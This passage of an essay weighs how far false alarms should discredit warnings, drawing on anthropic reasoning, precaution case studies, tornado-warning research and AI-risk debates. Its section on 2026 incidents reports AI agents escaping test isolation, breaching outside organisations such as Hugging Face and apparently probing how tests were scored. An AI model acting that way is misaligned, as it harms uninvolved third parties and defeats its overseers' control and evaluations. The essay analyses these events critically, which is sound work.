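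This defence does not help Penny Panic, because nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election until it becomes certain. Alexander says that listeners should start with some fixed chance per term and change it only when they get new evidence. A few terms without a dictatorship should destroy her credibility if she claims special knowledge and gives very high probabilities, but she should lose it slowly if she says 2%. Alexander's calculation about Ukraine also used the same 2% for every weapon, so someone who gives a low probability has some protection against being discredited even when the danger is constant.

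Whether a danger is growing depends on whether its causes are growing. The rate of large asteroid impacts barely changes from one century to the next, so a quiet century does not make an impact "overdue". Flying has become safer as airlines learned from crashes. The weapons sent to Ukraine became more powerful, which might have brought Putin closer to the limit of what he would tolerate, but each delivery may also have made the next one seem less provocative. AI systems are certainly becoming more capable. That is good evidence that they could do more damage if they were misused or went wrong, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe becomes more likely every year, because defences and methods of control may also improve.

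The defence is also easy to abuse, since any warner can say after a year without disaster that the danger is still building up. It is more convincing from someone who names the quantity that is rising and says roughly how far it would have to rise without harm to change their mind. A doctor who objects to every dose with the same confidence, however many the patient has taken safely, is ignoring evidence.

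### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning is self-defeating if people heed it and so prevent the harm, as when villagers' shouting drives off a wolf they never see. The millennium bug is a real case, which programmers spent years repairing before 2000.

These warnings are forecasts of what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 90% chance of failing this year as it stands, and a 5% chance if the company strengthens the wall. A doubter says it will hold either way, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the company does nothing and the dam holds, the listener's confidence in the engineer's view should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the company strengthens the wall and the dam holds, the listener learns almost nothing about who was right. Confidence in the engineer's view should fall only to about 49%, because she also expected the strengthened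 dam to hold.

To judge an old warning, people need to know how much was done about it and how well that worked. If strengthening the wall would only have halved the risk, from 90% to 45%, confidence in the engineer's theory should fall to about 35%.

Someone whose warning was false can also claim that precautions prevented the disaster, just as someone who beats a drum every night to keep wolves away can point out that no wolves have come. Two kinds of evidence can help test the claim: what happened in a similar place where people ignored the warning, such as a dam that nobody strengthened, and what people discovered while taking the precaution. If the workmen strengthening a dam found cracks all through the rock, the engineer who gave the warning deserves credit even though the dam never failed, but she probably doesn't if they found solid rock.

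### Catastrophes that nobody survives to record

Every past warning of imminent human extinction has been a false alarm. But if one had come true, nobody would be alive to look back on it, so some researchers have concluded that these false alarms are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Tegmark and Bostrom wrote in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's survival for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security". Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped. They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on our survival. For example, exotic particles have not turned any other planet in the solar system into a black hole, and people on Earth might have lived to notice such an event.

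Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light, would leave no such witnesses, so they used the date when the Earth formed, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen to a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

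Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* and gave a simple model of it. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in some long period, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 1,000 Earths, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 Earths without an eruption gives 550 with people, and on only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, would they find geological evidence of an eruption. People who took 1 in 11 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For disasters certain to kill everyone, the three wrote, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

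Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half of the evidence, which is that people are much more likely to survive if eruptions are rare. Over 11 periods in the same model, only about one Earth in 700 still has people at the end if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, compared with about two in five if the chance is 1 in 11. Survivors on very dangerous planets would see misleadingly quiet records, but there would be very few of them.

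The two effects cancel. Suppose the survivors find one eruption in the 11 periods. That record is about 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is 1 in 2. They also had to survive the eruption, but the chance of that was 10% at either rate, so it makes no difference. They can estimate the rate as they would for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

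Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's rocks, finds no fatal eruption and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same evidence. Unlike Jill, he could not have found a fatal eruption. Thomas thinks this difference is irrelevant, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had.

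Between these positions, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, accepted that survivorship could distort the record but found that the distortion is usually small. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a constant annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. They then supposed that humans had to reach a further stage, such as science, before anyone could examine the record. If that stage arrives by chance, the upper limit on the risk changes by less than a factor of two, however long the stage takes on average. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history. The correction is severe only if science needs a long and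 nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks even their small correction is a mistake.

Thomas seems to have the better argument, though a little of the anthropic shadow may remain under unusual assumptions. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), Lukas Finnveden started with even odds between a 50% and a 10% risk of extinction per period. By ordinary reasoning, surviving one period lowers the probability of the higher risk to about 36%. If there is a second inhabited planet and we apply one disputed theory of how observers should reason about their place in the world, that probability falls only to 38.5%. Another participant, Trammell, replied that even this gap comes from a different puzzle about observers.

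The dispute matters less for new technologies than for volcanoes. Tegmark and Bostrom, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, say that their limits do not cover most dangers that people create, such as engineered microbes. For these dangers, the main weakness of a clean record is that it is short. A technology with a 1% annual chance of ending humanity would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years, and a Martian historian could not tell it from a safe one any better than we could.

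### Keeping score

Some people who worry about AI say they hesitate to speak because one false alarm could damage the credibility they will need later. But warnings would serve no purpose if everyone waited until the danger was undeniable. One proposal is to collect detailed records of what people and movements have predicted and score those predictions properly, instead of denouncing every warning about a danger that fails to appear.

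A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose three people give probabilities for the same 20 dangers, and none of the harms occurs. The person who said 0% each time gets a perfect average score of 0, the one who said 5% gets 0.0025, and the one who said 90% gets 0.81. The cry-wolf argument should likewise count against people who exaggerated the risk much more than against those who gave modest warnings.

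If one of the 20 harms does occur, the person who said 5% scores 0.0475 and the person who said 0% scores 0.05, so the first is now slightly ahead. The consequences of following their advice differ much more. If each precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100, acting on all 20 warnings costs 20 units, while ignoring them leads to a loss of 100. A useful record would therefore include these costs and losses as well as the accuracy of the forecasts. It would still be of little help in judging risks of one in a thousand or less, for which nobody has enough cases.

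The main objection is that many warnings are too vague to score. "There will be a wolf attack some day" gives no date or probability, so it can never score badly, and a scoring system might encourage warners to be this vague. Listeners can respond by giving such warnings no credit, so that a person who makes only claims that could not fail has no track record rather than a good one.

Some honest warners do not know when the harm will come, and even a dated forecast can take a long time to test. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI might become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. But a warner can usually predict a smaller, earlier event that should happen if she is right. For example, an engineer who expects a dam to fail but cannot say when can still predict how much water will seep through it next spring.

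## What the record shows about false alarms and missed threats

Critics of precaution often say that regulators waste money and lose useful products by acting on false warnings. Before the European Environment Agency published its first volume of case studies on ignored warnings in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation and checked each one.

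### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passed two tests. An authority must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which begins at 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international panels where these existed, then on reviews by national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles. Their list of cases divides up like this:

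| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No authority acted on the warning | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

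The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research suggested that the mechanism behind those cancers was not relevant to humans. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a fungal disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They were then slow to approve other irradiated foods as evidence grew that these were safe. The fourth case is the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, described below. Hansen and Tickner think the original decision was defensible in all four cases, given what people knew at the time.

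They conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. I don't think their count can support a claim that general, because of how cases were put on the list and how false positives were defined.

### Who chose the cases, and what counted as false

Most of the 88 cases came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation. If these critics picked their best examples and 28 of them turned out to be real dangers, that weakens their case. But the cases are not a random sample of government precautions, so 4 in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. A rule that stopped a small firm from selling a harmless glue, for example, would probably not have made the list.

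The European Environment Agency's own case studies have the opposite bias, since the first volume consisted entirely of ignored warnings. Only five of the 34 case studies across both volumes describe precautionary action, according to the agency's *More or less precaution?*. Hansen and Tickner say that false positives are rare compared with missed threats, but the two sets of cases were chosen for different purposes, so comparing them cannot show which error is more common.

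The definition also contains a burden of proof. A case counted as false only if scientists were confident that there was no danger, and such confidence is hard to reach. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Without the unsettled cases, the cases where nobody acted, and the disputes about other risks, 32 cases remain, of which four, or one in eight, were false. If regulators had acted on all the unsettled cases and half eventually proved harmless, there would be 20 false positives in 64 cases, or nearly a third.

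Under Hansen and Tickner's classification, a danger could count as real even if it was much smaller than people had feared. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitudes, but that most forests were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk, which seems right. But they have no category for real dangers that regulators overestimated, although excessive regulation of minor risks is one of the critics' main complaints.

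The same count had appeared earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that their article called many very uncertain risks "real", for example by sometimes treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Under such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could be classified as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few would turn out to be false positives.

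Hansen and Tickner count a false alarm as a regulatory error only if an authority acted on it, so they leave out the scare over the MMR vaccine. A 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, and many British parents then refused the vaccine. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving the scare out makes sense in a study of regulators, but it was still a false alarm, and it led people to give up a useful protection.

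A second count, by the sociologist Allan Mazur, gives a very different figure. He examined 31 controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not valid, so 42% were false alarms. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it proved true.

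Mazur's sample is small and contains only warnings that became controversial. He also recognised that his pattern is unreliable in individual cases. For example, Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, wrote as a journalist rather than as a researcher at an institution.

We can't learn much from either count about catastrophes that have never happened. A warning about a chemical can be partly right, because the chemical may harm only a few people. Researchers can also feed the chemical to rats, compare workers who handle it with workers who don't, and look again after 30 years. Nobody can study human extinction in these ways, so past warnings about chemicals are a poor reference class for it. Hansen and Tickner found few parallels even among their four false positives, and concluded that each risk is unique.

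### Asbestos

Asbestos shows how much harm a missed threat can do. It resists fire and insulates well, so builders used it in ships, factories, schools and houses. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. In a 1930 government study, Merewether and Price found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Britain introduced rules on factory dust the next year but did not ban white asbestos, the most widely used type, until 1999. More than 2,000 people a year in Britain still die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, often after breathing the dust decades earlier.

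That delay between exposure and disease made the danger easy to underestimate. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, which is common among smokers, so a doctor who saw one case could not easily tell what had caused it. With other substances, such as vinyl chloride, regulators acted promptly after doctors found between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer, according to the European Environment Agency. The agency also includes asbestos among the products whose makers used gaps in the science to manufacture doubt.

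The 1898 warning did not justify every precaution that governments later took. It concerned dust in factories, and good evidence that asbestos caused cancer came decades later. Better ventilation would have been a sensible first response and would not have required anyone to give up fireproof materials. A total ban also has drawbacks. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, complains in an article published by Cambridge Network that householders who replace old ceiling boards containing very little asbestos must treat them like truly hazardous waste. This is a nuisance, but a small one compared with thousands of asbestos deaths a year.

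Asbestos appears twice among the 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classified asbestos in schools as a real risk, and asbestos in hair dryers as an alarm on which no authority had acted. The danger depends on how much fibre people breathe, so a warning about one use of asbestos may be correct while a warning about another is exaggerated.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. It had clearly passed from person to person, and Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it. Experts believed that large epidemics came about every 11 years, which made the next one due in 1977.

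In 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire US population against swine flu. A government memo argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The programme vaccinated nearly 43 million people in its first ten weeks, according to *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, an account by the CDC, the US public health agency that ran it. No swine flu epidemic occurred.

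Meanwhile, doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), a national survey, found 1,098 patients who fell ill over four months, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of those 532 would have developed the disease anyway. The survey estimated the extra risk to adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases among the 43 million people vaccinated.

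The programme's budget was $137 million. Hansen and Tickner cite estimates that the 1968 pandemic caused $3.9 billion in losses and 33,000 deaths in the United States. If the vaccine would have averted half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, the action threshold was 137/(0.5 × 3,900), or about 7%. Federal and state agencies spent about $124 million on the programme, and Hansen and Tickner think compensation and legal costs added roughly $100 million. With a total of $224 million, the threshold would have been between 11% and 12%. Counting the lives that a vaccine might have saved would lower the threshold considerably.

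So the decision could have been right even if a pandemic was unlikely. The White House budget office rightly asked how likely the virus was to return, but the experts had little to base an answer on. In a British experiment, six volunteers received the virus and four developed symptoms, all minor. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but six people are too few to show that a virus is mild. If a virus killed 2% of the people it infected, six infected people would still have about an 89% chance of all surviving.

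A better objection is that the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, as one member of the official advisory committee suggested. The manufacturers did have to decide quickly, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. But this deadline applied only to production. A stockpile would have protected the country against a shortage without causing any cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

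The planners feared that influenza would spread faster than they could deliver the doses. In 1957 the epidemic had arrived early, when only about a quarter of the available vaccine had reached patients. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had warned of a pandemic in a newspaper article in February 1976, still defended immediate vaccination years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar (2006), two officials who helped run the programme, were less definite in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They say the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate, although they think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

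Hansen and Tickner also count some benefits. Doctors learned more about Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the government set up a national system for detecting diseases. Both were useful, but the government could have paid for them without vaccinating 43 million people against an epidemic that never came.

### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. People feared that power stations, banks and hospitals would stop working at midnight on 31 December 1999. Programmers spent years finding and correcting the dates, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at around $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the work prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary.

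The United States and Britain prepared thoroughly for the Y2K computer bug, while Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less. The countries that did less did not have much more trouble, as they should have if unrepaired computers were likely to bring down essential services. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that this, together with the lack of serious failures among small businesses that had done little, showed that much of the spending had been needless.

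The comparison is informative, but the countries were not independent tests. Russia relied less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could also install software that American companies had already corrected and copy methods that others had tried. So Italy's quiet New Year shows that a country could get by with less work after others had done a great deal, but not what would have happened if nobody had done any.

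Small businesses are also a poor guide to large ones. Waiting for a fault and then fixing it was probably the cheapest policy for a shop, which could correct a wrong invoice date by hand. But it was reckless for a bank, which might be unable to trade if it miscalculated interest on a million accounts.

Some of the errors that programmers missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault for months. The bug would have caused many more errors if nobody had looked for it. But the prediction that society would break down is much more doubtful, and the experience of the less prepared countries is evidence against it.

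Even so, some of the cheapest precautions guarded against the worst outcomes. For example, Russia and the United States worked together to make sure a computer fault would not look like a nuclear attack.

### Have people who warn about AI been wrong before?

The journalist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended. This would be a good objection if the advocates had predicted that those systems would end the world.

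Around the start of 2025, a writer sympathetic to these advocates searched for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Several prominent articles and posts accused the advocates of false alarms, but none cited such a prediction. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence that there were none, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them followed the writer because they had similar views, and the writer alone decided what counted. A fair audit would need a list of public statements that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

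The replies did contain some complaints about policy. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations as ones that might threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. It proposed outside audits, and a halt to development if a company could not show that its model was trustworthy. Models above the lower limit were already in use and had caused no catastrophe.

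The Future Society did not predict that these models would cause a catastrophe, so their harmlessness does not prove it wrong. But someone who calls for a burdensome precaution is claiming that the danger is likely enough to justify it, and this claim can be mistaken. If a group keeps proposing strict controls on systems that turn out to be harmless, listeners should begin to suspect that it sets its limits too low.

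Several well-known appeals from 2023 also asked for precautions without predicting a disaster by any particular date. An open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some activists have gone further. A reply on Twitter said that the protest group StopAI had claimed that any model trained with more than 10^23 operations might cause human extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this, but thought it plausible. If the group did make the claim, it exaggerated, but it would be unfair to judge every researcher by that.

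People also often cite GPT-2, a program that could write paragraphs of fairly convincing text. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, published only a small version because it feared people would use the full version to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people remember OpenAI as having called a harmless program too dangerous to release.

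OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned misinformation, not extinction. The company's fears do seem to have been exaggerated, and other researchers had to wait nine months for the full model. But the delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, and it released the model when it found little. GPT-2 therefore belongs on a list of AI warnings that were followed by little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system could escape human control.

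### The incidents of 2026

Some warnings were about an event smaller and earlier than extinction. For years, researchers had said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might do things nobody had authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

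METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Those that joined seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

There were other such cases. On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That same month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

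The warning about unauthorised action came true, and the intrusion harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. It also undermините the assurance that developers would notice at once if their agents got out of control, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for warnings of extinction. Someone who expects AI to escape human control permanently would have expected events like these, but so would someone who thinks that developers are careless and that agents will often do damage until engineers learn to contain them. Suppose a listener thought such an intrusion had a 90% chance of happening by now if those warnings were right, and a 60% chance if they were wrong. If the listener started with 10% confidence in the warnings, the intrusion should raise it to about 14%.

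OpenAI had set its agents to work on cyberattacks, so it is less surprising that they attacked something than if they had been doing customer service. The agents also seem to have been trying to get information about a test, and METR did not report an attempt to seize power or avoid being switched off. An agent that kept running after its developer had seriously tried to stop it would be much stronger evidence for the warnings of extinction.

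## Whether people stop responding after false alarms

False alarms might make people less likely to respond to later warnings, even when they have little reason to doubt them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. If it is strong, a correct warning may save nobody because people have stopped listening, and anyone who sees a danger has a reason to keep quiet until it is nearly certain. Emergency planners have worried about this for decades, but results from studies conflict on how often it happens.

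### Shocks and tokens

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people in a laboratory with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy, and his 1984 book *Cry Wolf* became the starting point for later research. But his subjects had little to go on except the warning, whereas people who hear a siren at home can look out of the window or ring a neighbour, and they may go down to the cellar even if they only half believe the siren.

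Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured people's behavior in a game played for small amounts of real money. In each of 100 rounds, a student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. For half the students the cost was 75 tokens, so paying was worthwhile only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. Some of these students saw the exact probability in each round, some saw only advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither.

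When paying was the better choice, students paid 88% of the time if they saw the probability, 62% if they saw only the advice, and 22% if they had no forecast. The advice worked slightly better than the probability when it told students to take the risk, which they would probably have done anyway.

Bolton and Katok think the cry-wolf effect was stronger with bare advice because the advice sounded more certain than it was. Their statistical model covers all the students who received forecasts, including those for whom paying cost only 25 tokens. It implies that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of following advice to do something unusual by about 9% if students saw only the advice, and by about 5% if they saw the probability. The wrong forecasts include reassuring ones that came before a loss, so these figures mix false alarms with missed threats. In a second study, explaining to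 some students how the advice was worked out made little difference, but students who saw the probability were again more willing to pay when they should.

Missed threats can change behaviour too. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues, which Nautilus also describes, people spent points on protection over ten imaginary seasons. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even in seasons forecast to be safe.

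### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes provide more realistic evidence, because many Americans have heard tornado warnings that turned out to be false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratio typically varied, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

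Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence that the cry-wolf effect causes deaths, but it is indirect. They accounted for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and how early the warnings came. But they had no record of who took shelter, so something else about the areas with many false alarms could explain some of the deaths.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, asking them within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which fits the casualty figures. But a county's false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

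A larger survey found no such effect on behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, where tornadoes kill more people than in any other part of the country. On average, respondents thought 39% of their local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the average in their counties' records was about 87%. People in the counties with the highest false alarm ratios did not give higher estimates than people elsewhere. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether someone had taken shelter or made other preparations.

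Lim and colleagues also found, oddly, that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted. Someone who thought 60% of warnings were false had about 27% higher odds of reporting that they had acted than someone who thought 30% were. Perhaps people who shelter every time are more likely to notice when nothing happens. The survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, so there were few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

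The respondents did not seem to resent false alarms much. They reported more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a warning proved false. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical. However, what people say they will do in a future tornado is weak evidence of how they will act.

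### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have a system that alerts them when two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five control centres and classified 47% as false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, and did not respond to them more slowly.

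A journal version of the research, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across the centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

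Controllers could do this because they were watching the same aircraft on their own screens. A person with a second source of information can ignore a false alarm without becoming careless about real danger. Drivers may be in a similar position. In the experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored the warning sounds once some were false alarms, whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. Most people who hear a warning about a dam or a virus cannot check it nearly as easily.

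### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a false alarm. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or at the wrong time, or if nobody can confirm that one occurred. A family that finds a neighbour's barn flattened is unlikely to consider the warning false. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed regarded such storms as near misses. Others called a warning false if their own property had not been in danger, and some did not know what a false alarm was.

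This helps to explain why respondents put the ratio at 39% when the official figure was 87%. Trainor and colleagues found that the official ratio affected people's behaviour but not their estimates of it, which is harder to explain. People may pick up habits from their neighbours without thinking about percentages, or the counties may differ in some way the survey did not measure.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also affect how people respond to later warnings. A forecaster who says "the storm was rotating, but no tornado formed" keeps more credibility than one who says nothing. Yet Trainor and colleagues note that the weather service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to limit scepticism. That seems sensible, but the tornado surveys did not test it by giving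 an explanation to some people and not to others.

Studies also differ in which responses they measure. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the weather service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. But someone who has lost some trust may still go to the cellar, since that takes only a few minutes, and be less willing to evacuate for a week.

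Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, at the University of Washington, tested how people respond to winter weather warnings, and their results have been interpreted in two ways. PreventionWeb described them as the first evidence that false alarms make people less willing to comply with weather warnings, whereas Lim and colleagues cite the same work as showing that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. The experiment's other result is less disputed. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that gave a probability, which agrees with what Bolton and Katok found.

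Recent reports suggest that too many mobile phone alerts can be a problem even when the alerts are true. The research organisation RAND found that people in the American states with the most Amber Alerts (messages about abducted children) were also the most likely to switch emergency alerts off. Texas had the highest opt-out rate, at 29.5%, according to CBS News' *Too many Amber Alerts may be causing "notification fatigue"* (2026). One woman staying beside the Guadalupe River in July 2025 ignored a flood warning because she thought the sound was another Amber Alert. She had stopped looking at her phone when it made that sound, though she had not lost faith in flood forecasts. Her family survived, but more than 100 people died in the flood.

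A Latvian survey found a similar pattern. In Latgale, where phone alerts had been most frequent over the previous year, 6% of people said they acted at once and 18% said they ignored the alerts completely, according to LASI.LV's *Trauksmes signāls skan, bet rīkojas tikai 9%*. Both figures were 9% for Latvia as a whole. A psychologist quoted in the article attributes this to "danger fatigue", but people in Latgale may differ from other Latvians in other ways, and the survey did not follow anyone over time.

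### When fewer warnings save more

If false alarms do reduce compliance, the best time to warn may change. The basic rule is to warn whenever the probability p is above the action threshold, C/L. Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q, the chance that someone who hears a warning acts on it. On a day with a warning, the average cost is then

qC + (1 − q)pL.

If q is the same however often forecasters warn, the best threshold is still C/L. Low compliance reduces the savings from every warning in the same proportion, so forecasters have no reason to drop any of them. But Roulston and Smith suppose that compliance rises when forecasters warn only of more probable dangers. In their simplest version, the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so 10% of people act if the threshold is 10%. If every forecast probability is equally common and the precaution costs almost nothing, the best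 threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. A threshold of 1% would save very little, because only one person in a hundred would act. The UK's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify a figure that high.

A smaller example shows the trade-off. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and averts a loss of 100, so it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 5%. A season has 20 days with a 10% danger and 4 days with a 50% danger. If everyone complies, warning on all 24 days averts an expected loss of 20 × 10 + 4 × 50 = 400 and costs 24 × 5 = 120, saving 280. Warning only on the 4 most dangerous days averts 200 and costs 20, saving 180. But if compliance is 50% under the first policy, where on average 20 of the 24 warnings are false alarms, and 90% under the second, the first policy saves 140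 and the second saves 162.

| Policy | Saving with full compliance | Compliance | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on all 24 days | 280 | 50% | 140 |
| Warn only on the 4 worst days | 180 | 90% | 162 |

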